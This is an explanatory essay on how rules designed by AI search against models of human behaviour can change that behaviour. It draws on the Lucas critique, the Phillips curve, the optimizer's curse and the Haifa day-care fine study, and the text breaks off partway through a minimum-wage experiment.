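# How rules designed by AI change the behaviour they were modelled on

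## Why a new rule can outdate the model used to design it

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with choosing rules. A rule here is any procedure that turns people's actions into payoffs or decisions, such as a government's tax schedule, an auction house's method for deciding who pays what, or a lender's formula for turning a customer's history into a credit score. Economists call such a procedure a mechanism or an institution. Once a rule is set, people act with it in mind.

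Traditionally, a theorist designing rules assumes that people calculate their own advantage correctly, then proves mathematically what they will do. This quickly gets hard. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that theorists had only partly solved an auction with two bidders and two items. Real people also calculate less well than the theory assumes, and care about things other than money. So some researchers now have an AI system search through many candidate rules and test each one on a model of how people actually behave.

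The model used to design a new rule is based on how people behave under the rules already in force. The new rule may change that behaviour, which would make the model out of date.

### The design sequence

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) names the design steps Acquire, Model, Optimize and Repeat. First, the designer collects records of what people did under the existing rules, which are the training rules. Next, the designer fits a human model, which is anything that predicts how people will act under a given rule. It may be a one-line equation, a language model prompted to answer as a person would, or a "virtual player", a neural network trained to imitate people's recorded choices in a game. A computer then searches for a better rule by proposing one, running it on the human model, scoring the result (by revenue, equality, votes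 or another goal the designer chooses), adjusting the rule and trying again. Finally, the designer tests the highest-scoring rule with real people. In Koster and colleagues' version, the designer then updates the human model with the new records and repeats the cycle.

The designer system tests nearly every candidate rule only on a model of human players, because training it on live players would be far too slow and expensive.

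Let θ be a rule, which could be a single number, such as a bonus rate, or the many weights of a neural network. Let D(θ) be the distribution of behaviour under that rule, meaning everything people might do and how often they do it. This notation comes from the theory of performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the theory. Call the training rule θ0 and the new rule θ1. The designer has samples from D(θ0) but needs to know D(θ1), and uses the human model, D̂, to estimate it. Fitting makes D̂(θ0) close to D(θ0) but does not make D̂(θ1) close to D(θ1), even though the search for a new rule relies entirely on D̂(θ1).

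A performative shift is a change in people's behaviour caused by adopting a rule chosen in this way. Designers usually want people to change, so a shift becomes a problem when it differs from the predicted one. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the designer's position as a paradox, because finding a good rule requires a good model of human behaviour, and training that model requires data from people living under the rule.

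### Four sources of error

*Incentives outside the record.* A shop that has only ever discounted by 5 or 10 per cent knows little about what a half-price sale would do. More receipts from those discounts would help it describe their effects, but not predict the effect of a half-price sale. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument in 1976, that relationships estimated under one policy need not hold under another. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), named after a family of macroeconomic models, states the point formally. If behaviour results from a stable part (preferences and technology) combined with the current policy, a modeller who has learned the stable part can substitute a new policy and still predict correctly, while one who has fitted only the combined result will be wrong by however much the new policy changes that result.

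This helps only if the modeller has the stable part right, which is a demanding condition. Even then, swapping in the new rule takes work when people look ahead, because what they do today depends on the rule they expect tomorrow, and the modeller has to solve for their behaviour again. A group's behaviour can also change suddenly. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which spread abruptly once enough people owned one. Records from before such a change contain no examples of the later behaviour for a model to imitate.

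People take time to learn how to respond to a new rule. A driver may pay a new congestion charge for a month before finding a side street that avoids it. The plain notation D(θ) leaves out this delay. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the map from rule to behaviour "stateless", meaning that the same rule always produces the same behaviour, whether it has been in force for a week or two years. Old data can help a little if the records go back to when the training rules were new, because they then show how quickly people adapted to those rules. They still can't show which side streets drivers could use to avoid the new charge.

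*Changed norms, beliefs or preferences.* A neighbour who gladly waters the plants for nothing may turn out to be busy once offered two pounds for it. Designers usually assume this away. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call the usual assumption separability: a payment changes the costs and benefits of an act and leaves people's other motives for it alone. Their own model drops it. If s is the subsidy for each unit a person gives to a common project, the person's benefit from giving one more unit is

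φ + s + λ₀(1 + λc·1[s>0] + λm·s)

Here φ is the giver's own share of what the project yields, and λ₀ is goodwill without a payment. The term 1[s>0] equals one if there is a payment and zero otherwise, so λc measures how much the presence of any payment changes goodwill. λm measures the effect of the payment's size. Under separability, λc and λm are both zero.

Suppose the training rules paid nothing. Then s was zero in every record, and both terms drop out. We can estimate φ + λ₀ from these records, but we can't learn anything about λc or λm, however many more we collect under the same rules.

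A new rule can also change what people believe about each other. If a tax office announces stiff penalties, the public may infer that cheating is common. Some changes last. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes noticed that they ate much more pasta while living in Italy. What they ate back in Bogotá or Santa Fe would show whether they had acquired a taste for it or were only following local habit. If a new rule changes people's preferences in a similarly lasting way, withdrawing it will not bring back D(θ0).

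One of the four errors is modelling different people from those the new rule will apply to, as when a café tests its menu on office workers in March and serves it to tourists in August. This is the only one of the four that better data from the old rules can remove, because the designer can sample the right people or give more weight to records that resemble them. The exception is when the new rule itself attracts different people. A generous bonus, for example, may attract bonus hunters, who will be missing from the old records because the old rule gave them no reason to turn up.

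### A bonus that stops working

An invented example shows how little warning the data may give. A savings club adds a bonus b to whatever its members pay into a common fund, so that b = 0.2 means 20 pence on each pound. Over the years the club has tried bonuses from 0 to 20 per cent. With no bonus, members paid in 30 per cent of their spare money; with a 20 per cent bonus they paid in 40 per cent; and everything in between lay on the line

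contribution = 0.30 + 0.5b

The line fits the data perfectly. A designer who wants contributions to be as high as possible can set any bonus b up to 80 per cent. The predicted contribution rises with b, so the designer chooses the maximum, b = 0.8, which gives a predicted contribution of 0.70.

But the members have other uses for their money, so they follow the line only until they are paying in 45 per cent.

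| Bonus b | Model's prediction | What members pay in | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Members contribute 0.45 of their spare money, where the club expected 0.70. The club also overpays, since the bonus at b = 0.8 costs 36 pence for every pound of spare money (0.8 × 0.45), while a 30 per cent bonus would have brought in the same contributions for 13.5 pence.

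The incentive was outside the range of the record, and nobody in this example learned anything, changed their values or left the club. If the designer had observed ten times as many members at bonuses of 0 to 20 per cent, it would have fitted the same line and still chosen 0.8, with more confidence.

### Why the search finds the model's mistakes

A model may overestimate how well some rules will work and underestimate others. A search for the highest predicted score is more likely to choose a rule the model overestimates, so the overestimate in this case was not just bad luck.

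Let S(θ) be the true score of a rule and R(θ) the model's error, so that the model's score is S(θ) + R(θ). A rule can reach the top of that list by being good or by being overrated. Underrated rules sink, nobody adopts them, and nobody finds out. If θ̂ is the rule the search picks and θ* is the rule that is truly best, then θ̂ must have the higher model score:

S(θ̂) + R(θ̂) ≥ S(θ*) + R(θ*)

and therefore

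R(θ̂) − R(θ*) ≥ S(θ*) − S(θ̂) ≥ 0

The model overestimates the chosen rule by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. The difference between the two errors is at least as large as the designer's loss from not choosing the best rule.

The errors can come from random noise alone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one, then picks the option with the highest estimate. No single estimate is biased upwards, but because the analyst picks the highest, the chosen option looks to be worth 0.85 on average. More data does reduce this kind of error. A hundred times as many observations would cut the random error to a tenth, and the average overestimate from 0.85 to 0.085.

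A model of the wrong shape is a worse problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case in which a treatment can have any strength from 0 to 1. To put numbers into the paper's formula, suppose the benefit rises steadily to 1 at strength 0.99, then drops to zero at strength 1. The analyst has infinitely many observations, with strengths assigned at random across the whole range, and fits a straight line from the origin. The line's average squared error is about 0.003, which most people would call excellent. But the line is highest at strength 1, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is zero.

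Splitting the data, so that one half chooses the treatment and the other half checks it, makes no difference, because both halves yield the same line. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sharp drop is unlikely when there is only one variable to set, but they argue that realistic problems have many variables, and so many more combinations of settings where a model can be too optimistic and still be accurate on average. That seems right, and it matters especially when AI designs the rules, since neural networks are attractive because they can express rules nobody would have written by hand. Checking a chosen policy against a model fitted to the same kind of data is also normal practice. Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported its benefit. They found that 53 checked the policy this way, and 35 of those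 used the same model that had picked it.

A designer can limit the search to rules similar to the training rules, but this will miss a better rule if it is very different from them. In the savings club, a ceiling of 20 per cent would have produced a correct prediction of 0.40 but missed the 0.45 available at 30 per cent.

### The public goods game and the held-out rule

Researchers who want to study all this with real people need a setting where they can change the rule at will and count what happens. Many use the public goods game. In the standard form that Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, describe, each of N players decides how much money to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by M and shares it out equally. A player who starts with e and puts in c ends the round with

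e − c + (M/N) × (everyone's contributions added together)

A player gets back M/N coins for each coin they contribute. If M is greater than one but less than N, the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing.

Koster and colleagues used four players and a multiplier of 1.6. Say each player has 10 coins, one puts 6 into the fund, another puts in 4, and the other two keep theirs. The 10 coins in the fund become 16, and everyone receives 4. The player who gave 6 finishes with 8 coins, the one who gave 4 with 10, and the two who gave nothing with 14 each. If all four had given everything, each would have finished with 16.

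Suppose the coins and the multiplier stay the same, but the sharing formula changes so that each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution. Giving everything is now the most profitable choice no matter what the others do, whereas before it was giving nothing. In the notation above, θ is the sharing formula and D(θ) describes the players' contributions.

Under equal sharing, contributions usually fall as the rounds go by. A virtual player trained only on such games would learn to imitate people giving less and less, from records in which no coin returned more than 0.4 to its giver. To test whether it can also predict what people do under the proportional formula, researchers can treat that formula as a held-out rule, which means keeping some games played under it out of the training data and comparing the virtual player's predictions with what people did in them.

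This is a harder test than the usual one in machine learning, which sets aside some of the records, keeps the rules the same, and checks whether D̂(θ0) matches D(θ0). In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measure transfer error, which is a model's error on data from a new domain, such as a different pool of people or a different class of gambles. They compared models of how people value gambles and found that machine-learning algorithms beat standard economic models within a domain, but the economic models transferred better to new domains. A rule designer who chose between them by the usual test could easily pick the one that predicts worse under a new rule.

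Testing the model on a held-out rule can still miss the problem, depending on which rule is held out. Suppose the savings club had fitted its line to bonuses of 0 to 15 per cent and held out the 20 per cent bonus. The line would have correctly predicted that members would pay in 0.40, and the designer would have gone on to 80 per cent having found no error. A small trial at 50 per cent would have exposed the problem, because the line predicted 0.55 and members would have paid in 0.45. The useful rule to hold out lies in the direction the search will take, but the designer may not know that direction until the search has run.

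## The Phillips curve and Lucas's argument of 1976

Governments ran into this problem long before anyone used AI to search for rules. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment with wage growth in Britain from 1861 to 1957, and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists later drew the same curve for price inflation, and "Phillips curve" now refers to both. They also included an equation of this kind in large statistical models of the economy. When they simulated a policy of permanently higher inflation, the models predicted permanently lower unemployment.

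So the Phillips curve seemed to show that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that the reduction in unemployment would not last. Workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and average unemployment would return to where it started.

In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, and expansionary policy failed to bring unemployment down as the curve had predicted. The decade's oil shocks make it a less clean test of the explanation economists often give, that the forecast failed because people's expectations changed. Such shocks can raise prices and destroy jobs even if nobody changes how they form expectations. According to Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, the Keynesian economists behind many of the models replied that the models' parameters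 had stayed stable throughout the period.

### A cut in unemployment that disappears

Suppose that only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, and that the normal unemployment rate is 6 per cent:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation has averaged 2 per cent, with some years at 1 and some at 3, and people expect 2. An analyst who has records of inflation and unemployment, but not of expectations, will find that every year lies on the line

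unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

The government now raises inflation permanently by 4 points, to 6 per cent. The forecast from the line is that unemployment will fall by 2 points, to 4 per cent. Suppose that each year people close half the gap between the inflation they expect and the inflation they see.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Forecast unemployment | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
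| Before | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.75 |
| Eventually | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The forecast is exactly right in the first year, so a one-year trial would have confirmed it. Eventually, though, inflation is three times as high and unemployment is back where it started. If the government then returns inflation to 2 per cent while people still expect 6, unemployment rises to 8 per cent.

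### Lucas's general form

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), showed that the trouble goes well beyond the Phillips curve. The models of the time assumed that the economy moves from one period to the next according to

next period's y = F(y, x, θ, ε)

Here y stands for outcomes such as output and prices, x for whatever the government sets, ε for random shocks, and θ for the numbers that describe how people and firms behave. (In performative prediction, θ stands for the rule instead.) Economists estimated θ from past data, then calculated y for a different x.

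But θ summarises people's decisions, and sensible decisions depend on what people think the government will do next. Lucas therefore wrote policy as a rule, x = G(y, λ, η), where λ is the rule's parameters and η is random noise, and let behaviour depend on the rule:

next period's y = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε)

A new λ changes both x and θ, but the standard method counted only the change in x. In the example, λ is the average inflation rate that the government aims for, and the relevant θ is the intercept of the analyst's line, which equals 6 + 0.5λ. The intercept rises from 7 to 9 when λ rises from 2 to 6. All the analyst's records come from λ = 2, so they provide only one point on the relationship between the intercept and λ, which isn't enough to estimate its slope.

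Even the 0.5 is not safe. In Lucas's model of the Phillips curve, sellers see the price of their own product before they know what is happening to prices in general. A baker who sees bread getting dearer should bake more if people want more bread, but not if all prices are rising. Lucas's sellers attribute to their own market a share of any price surprise equal to

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, sellers treat half of a surprise as real demand. If the general price level becomes nine times as variable as relative prices, they treat a tenth of it that way. A government that makes demand more erratic in order to exploit the curve will weaken the response it was counting on.

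Economists had tested the Friedman–Phelps claim by simulating permanent inflation on the big models, and the results uniformly contradicted it. Lucas showed why these results did not settle the question. Suppose half of any rise in inflation carries over into the next year, and people know this. An analyst will then find that each point of inflation this year lowers unemployment by 0.5 points, while each point of last year's inflation raises it by 0.25. Adding these up suggests that a permanent extra point of inflation lowers unemployment permanently by 0.25 points, even though the true long-run effect is zero.

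Such models can forecast well and still be a poor guide to policy. Forecasters in the 1970s routinely shifted an equation's intercept after a run of errors in one direction. In the example, an analyst who did this would raise the intercept from 7 to 8, then 8.5, then 8.75. The forecasts a year ahead would be respectable, but the model would still imply that policymakers should raise inflation.

The standard method can also underestimate a policy's effect. An investment tax credit lets a firm take part of the cost of new machinery off its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, who produced the best estimates of the time, treated every credit as permanent. But a firm that expects to lose the credit next year has a reason to buy now, which is why a government would use one to fight a recession. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. With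 a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, switching it on raises the capital stock firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts.

Lucas argued that if a government changes its rule openly and people understand the new one, an economist has some chance of working out θ(λ). If it makes a series of unexplained decisions, people will learn the new pattern slowly and unevenly, and nobody can forecast how. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to predict citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". This is hard to do when the rule consists of a neural network's weights, which people can't easily understand.

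### Deep parameters

Economists responded by modelling the stable part of behaviour, preferences and technology, instead of fitting θ directly. They call the parameters that describe preferences and technology "deep" parameters. Given these and a rule, the economist works out everyone's best decision, which gives θ(λ). Usually the model also assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average given the rule in force. In the example, an economist who knew the first equation and assumed that people would come to expect 6 per cent inflation would have correctly predicted 6 per cent unemployment. This approach grew into the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models that central banks use today.

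But deep parameters can shift too. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that a payment can change what people want, and Lucas noted that technology drifts independently of policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, point out that if a theory misdescribes people's aims, their constraints or how they form expectations, a change of policy can shift the theory's supposedly fixed parameters, just as it shifts those of older models.

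A more awkward objection is that the critique also applies to its own remedy. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits this objection to Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon. One way to see the problem is that the usual exercise compares two rules as though each would last for ever, then has the government switch between them. People who have seen governments change rules will not believe that any rule is permanent, and will act on their guess about the next one.

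### How much it matters in practice

Almost nobody disputes the logic of Lucas's argument, but for two decades few people checked whether the effect is large enough to ruin a forecast. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence supporting the critique. Their own example, the demand for money in Britain, was evidence against it.

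Studies that found little evidence for the Lucas critique relied on a test of "super exogeneity", which asks whether a fitted relationship stays the same when the process behind the policy variable changes. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, tried this test on data from a simulated economy in which the critique held and mattered. In samples of the small size that economists usually have, the test could not detect it. The weakness of the test may therefore explain much of the lack of evidence.

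Estrella and Fuhrer tested three models on American data from 1966 to 1997, a period that includes the Federal Reserve's abrupt change of operating procedures in October 1979. One was a backward-looking model, in which inflation and output depend only on their own past and on past interest rates. The other two were forward-looking models of the kind Lucas's argument had inspired. These were designed to stay stable when policy changed, but they showed much stronger evidence of a shift in 1979 than the backward-looking model did. If nothing had changed that year, a shift as large as the one measured in the backward-looking model would occur by chance about 35 per cent of the time. The figure was 0.15 per cent for the better forward-looking model and far below one in a billion for the simpler one.

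This result counts against those particular models, but it is weaker evidence against Lucas than it seems. The simpler forward-looking model fitted so badly that its inflation predictions moved in the opposite direction to actual inflation even before 1979, so its failure is a poor test of whether a model needs a theory of preferences. The backward-looking model also failed when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the date of the break by computer instead of fixing it in advance, with a break in 1983 and a probability of about 2 per cent.

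To see what evidence to expect if Lucas were right, Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which the critique applies by construction, because people look ahead and know the central bank's rule. Each economy had 30 years under one rule and then 30 under another. The two rules differed roughly as much as estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour before and after about 1980. He fitted a backward-looking model to the results and tested it for a break, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Across the combinations of economy and rules, each simulated 5,000 times, the median detection rate was 6 per cent and the highest was 15.8 per cent.

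Rudebusch also compared the fitted coefficients directly and found that they had hardly moved, which suggests that the test was not to blame for the low detection rates. The result depends on how strongly the economy responds to interest rates. When he roughly doubled that response, to a value he considered extreme, the highest detection rate rose to 45 per cent. Lubik and Surico dispute the reassuring reading, arguing that the standard tests miss breaks because they assume that shocks are equally large before and after the change of policy.

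On balance, the old relationships seem to have held up fairly well under the changes that the Federal Reserve actually made. It adjusted how strongly interest rates responded to inflation and output, which was a real but ordinary change of rule. Rudebusch cautions that a model which survives these changes may still be unsuitable for judging rules outside historical experience. Similarly, the savings club's straight line held only for bonuses of up to 30 per cent.

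### The case for small changes

Central banks have to set interest rates whether or not economists have found the deep parameters. According to *Monetary Policy Models*, a Brookings paper, many economists took the critique to mean that they had nothing useful to say about these month-to-month decisions and should study only the choice between rules. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that economists can still analyse some of these decisions. People infer the rule from what the government does, so an action that looks like ordinary variation gives them no reason to think the rule has changed. If they don't revise their beliefs, θ doesn't change and the old model still works.

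In the example, inflation has long moved between 1 and 3 per cent. If the government aims for 2.5 per cent for one year, nobody notices, and unemployment falls by a quarter of a point as forecast. Everybody would notice if it aimed for 6 per cent, or for 2.5 per cent every year for ten years. The forecast is therefore reliable only for small, short changes in policy, which can't achieve very much.

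Kitagawa and Martinalli (October 2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show how quickly an optimiser runs into this limit. They choose American interest rates for the eight quarters from the start of 2006, using only data available at the end of 2005. In one version, the central bank surprises the public every quarter while the public goes on expecting the old rule. Kitagawa and Martinalli accept that this assumption makes sense only for modest changes over short horizons. But the best path they compute requires large surprises for several quarters running, which makes it hard to believe that the public would go on expecting the old rule.

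Part of the trouble is that the usual method treats the best estimate of how the economy responds as if it were exact. Kitagawa and Martinalli compare this with a Bayesian method that averages over the plausible responses. In their simulations, the Bayesian method had the lower expected loss for at least 95 per cent of the parameter values they tried. It produced a smoother and more moderate path, though one that still needed large surprises.

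In the other version, the central bank announces its path in advance, and the forecast uses the measured effects of past announcements. This addresses the critique more directly because people's expectations are part of the policy. But it requires good measurements of how people react to news about interest rates at different horizons, and Kitagawa and Martinalli had measurements of only three such shocks. Under the plug-in method, the recommended announcement differed in shape and even in sign from the path recommended for surprises.

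### Can a transformer learn its way out?

The equations Lucas criticised were mostly linear, with few parameters. A transformer, the neural network behind language models, can fit far more complicated relationships, so perhaps it could learn θ(λ) from data without anyone writing down preferences. In December 2025 the economists Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas tried this in a blog post, *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?* They simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a small DSGE model of output, inflation and interest rates in which prices adjust slowly and people look ahead. They trained a transformer on economies with many parameter settings, then tested it on settings excluded from training, including a new policy rule.

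Over 50 periods the transformer's forecasts almost matched the true values, with small errors at the extremes. A linear model of the kind Lucas criticised had a mean squared error about ten times as large. The transformer did less well when Gupta and Imas used it to trace the effect of a single shock. Its estimates usually started in the right direction, but then oscillated and sometimes had the wrong sign. Gupta and Imas conclude that the network had learned something useful across rules, but not the structure of the economy, and that Lucas's critique still applies.

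The comparison favoured the transformer, which received the parameters of each simulated economy and the shocks that hit it. A real forecaster has neither. The blog whymacro, in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, adds that the test economies came from the same distribution as the training economies, and that the transformer did worse when another researcher, Apoorva Lal, tried parameters further outside that distribution. Gupta and Imas responded to the criticism about parameters and shocks with a second experiment, in which the transformer saw only the economic outcomes and still beat a standard statistical filter.

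A New Keynesian economy may also be an easy test of whether a model still predicts well after a policy change. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* reports experiments in which transformers trained under one policy rule had to predict outcomes under another. The error, in units scaled to the variables' normal variation, was 2.913 in a simple economy where the rule governs public spending, but only 0.194 in the New Keynesian economy, where the central bank doubled its response to inflation. Lucas's critique applies to both economies, but the new spending rule moved the first into states outside the network's training data, while the stricter central bank kept the second closer to its usual state.

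When the training data for the spending economy covered a range of rules, the error fell from 2.913 to 0.297, with the same amount of data. The tested rule lay inside that range, so the network was interpolating between rules. This is probably what Gupta and Imas's transformer did as well. It can learn θ(λ) if it sees enough different values of λ, which is what Lucas's argument would lead one to expect. (Some researchers make bolder claims for simulated agents that adapt to each new rule, and for language models.)

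Real economies don't supply that variety. The United States has had perhaps a handful of distinct monetary rules since the 1960s, so other rules have to be simulated, and any errors in the simulation carry over to the network. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025), which shares its title with the blog post, Chib and Tan trained a transformer on 10 per cent real data and 90 per cent simulations from an established DSGE model. The transformer forecast fairly well from 2017 onwards, but whymacro points out that it gave deflation a high probability when the largest surge in inflation since the 1980s arrived.

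## Day-care fines, minimum wages and what remains after a rule is removed

In the Phillips curve example, a government that cut inflation back to 2 per cent did not get its old unemployment rate back at once, because people still expected 6 per cent. Economists can seldom isolate this kind of effect in a real economy, because other conditions change between a policy's introduction and its withdrawal. Experimenters can isolate it much better by introducing a new rule, removing it, and comparing how people behave under the old rule before and after. Any difference is carry-over, an effect that outlasts the new rule. The term also covers a rule's effects on behaviour that it never governed.

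### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and if a parent was late, a teacher had to stay with the child. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random posted a notice that parents who came ten or more minutes late would be fined 10 shekels per child, added to the monthly bill. The fine was worth about $2.70. A babysitter then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a month of day care cost 1,400 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

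Most people would expect a fine to reduce lateness, and lateness to return once the fine has gone. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week, worked out from the weekly counts:

| Weeks | Rule in the six centres | Six centres | Four control centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 | 10 shekels | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–12 | 10 shekels | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| 13–16 | 10 shekels | 19.5 | 9.5 |
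| 17–20 | No fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled under the fine and stayed at that level after the day-care centres removed it. Most parents still came on time. With about 34 children in each centre, late pick-ups rose from roughly 5 per cent of all pick-ups to 11 per cent.

In week 5, the first week of the fine, late pick-ups in the six centres that introduced it averaged 6.5, lower than in any of the four weeks before. Four weeks later the average was 20. The early dip was probably chance, since late pick-ups also fell in the control centres that week. But a manager who tried the fine for a week without a control group would have wrongly decided that it worked.

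### Why the earlier records could not have predicted it

The rule in weeks 17 to 20 was the same as in weeks 1 to 4, so a human model that takes only the rule as its input must predict the same number of late pick-ups for both periods. If it were fitted to the first four weeks, it would predict 8, which is right for the first period but less than half the true number for the last.

What the model lacks is history. Let L(f, h) be the number of late pick-ups when the fine is f shekels, with h equal to one if the centre has ever charged a fine and zero if it hasn't. The study then gives three numbers:

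L(0, 0) = 8.0 before the fine

L(10, 1) = 19.5 under the fine, once behaviour had settled

L(0, 1) = 18.7 after the fine

Carry-over, L(0, 1) − L(0, 0), is 10.7 late pick-ups a week. Lateness in the control centres fell by about 1.8 over the same months, so a fairer estimate is 12.5. The effect of the price alone, in centres that had already had a fine, is L(10, 1) − L(0, 1), which is 0.8 and too small to distinguish from zero. The 10-shekel charge seems to have deterred hardly anyone. Nearly all of the change came from the introduction of a fine, whatever its price.

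Before week 5, every record had f = 0 and h = 0. During the fine, every record from the six centres had f = 10 and h = 1. Because f and h had always changed together, anyone with all the data up to week 16 could not have separated their effects and would have had to guess what would happen in week 17. Only records from a centre that had already charged a fine and dropped it could have helped.

### What changed in the parents

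The fine made lateness more expensive, so the change in incentives can't explain the result. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest several other things that may have changed.

Parents may have learned from the fine how strict the owner was. Before it, they did not know whether an owner would refuse to keep a child whose parents were late too often. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game in which strict owners can expel a child and mild owners can only charge a fine. Parents can't tell which kind they have, so they are late only a little. When the owner introduces a fine, they learn that the owner is mild. Parents for whom being late is worth more than 10 shekels are then late as often as they like, and they continue after the fine is cancelled because they still know the owner is mild. The model explains parents' behaviour before, during and after the fine without assuming that their preferences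 changed.

Another explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Without a fine, a teacher who waits with a child after hours is doing the parents a favour, and they feel they shouldn't abuse it. Once there is a charge, they are buying a service and can buy as much as they like. Economists call this crowding out, because the charge displaces a motive that had already been limiting lateness. This easily explains why lateness rose, but it has more difficulty explaining why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. For that, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not very economical. They also find it odd that parents took only two or three weeks to become much later, yet showed no sign of returning to their old behaviour in the four weeks after the fine ended.

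Lateness may also be stable at either a low or a high level. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for another, so a late parent causes real trouble when few others are late but almost none when many are. The fine could have moved a centre from the low level to the high one, and removing it would give no individual parent a reason to start arriving on time again.

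Gneezy and Rustichini reasonably conclude that they can't settle the matter with their data. It would have helped to observe families who joined a centre after the fine was removed, because those families would never have seen the notice on the board.

They do have some separate evidence that even a tiny payment can change how people see a task. They gave students a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some were also promised 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, while others were not told of any further payment. The students promised 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including those promised nothing extra. This result is consistent with a large negative λc in the formula from Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, where λc measures the effect of there being any payment at all. But the experiment measured performance only while the payment was on offer, so it provides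 no evidence about what happens after a payment stops.

### A repeat in Israel and a different result in France

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks and recorded each family separately. They also arranged for the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who had suggested some of the changes, to phone the managers and ask about the study. Lateness rose again under the 10-shekel fine and did not fall when the centres cancelled it. It was significantly higher after the fine than during it, but that comparison includes the fine's early weeks. If lateness climbed as gradually as it had in the first study, this would explain some of the difference.

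In the centres with a fine, the families that were already often late increased their lateness the most. Those families may gain the most from an extra half-hour, which would explain the pattern whether they had learned that the owner was mild or had stopped feeling guilty.

Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report the opposite result from Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that runs 32 after-school centres. From January 2013 the town fined parents who came after half past six. Late pick-ups fell by nearly 40 per cent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Lateness was already rare, at about 0.6 per cent of pick-ups.

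Unlike the Israeli fine, the French one grew with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also included parents in a working group that helped design the scheme, and had justified the fine to families by citing the trouble lateness caused staff rather than the money it cost. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features for the result. But the town made all the changes at once in every centre, so there is no control group and no way to tell which change mattered.

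The Asnières case is consistent with both main explanations of the Haifa result. In Haifa a parent could conclude that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, while in Asnières the notice made clear that worse could follow. The French town may also have preserved parents' sense of obligation by talking about the staff. A human model that described a fine only by its price would leave out these differences. The town was still charging the fine when the study ended, so the case provides no evidence about carry-over.

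### The minimum wage that firms went on paying

In a laboratory, researchers can record what people would have accepted as well as what they did accept. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, used this to study a minimum wage. They recruited 240 students in Zurich and ran ten sessions, each with six "firms" and 18 "workers". In every period the computer randomly matched each firm with three workers, and the firm made a single wage offer. A worker who turned it down earned nothing. The first worker a firm hired brought in 390 points, the second 350 and the third 260.

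Before seeing the offer, each worker had to state the lowest wage they would take, which economists call a reservation wage. In five sessions, people played 15 periods with no minimum wage and then 15 with a minimum of 220. The other five sessions used the reverse order.

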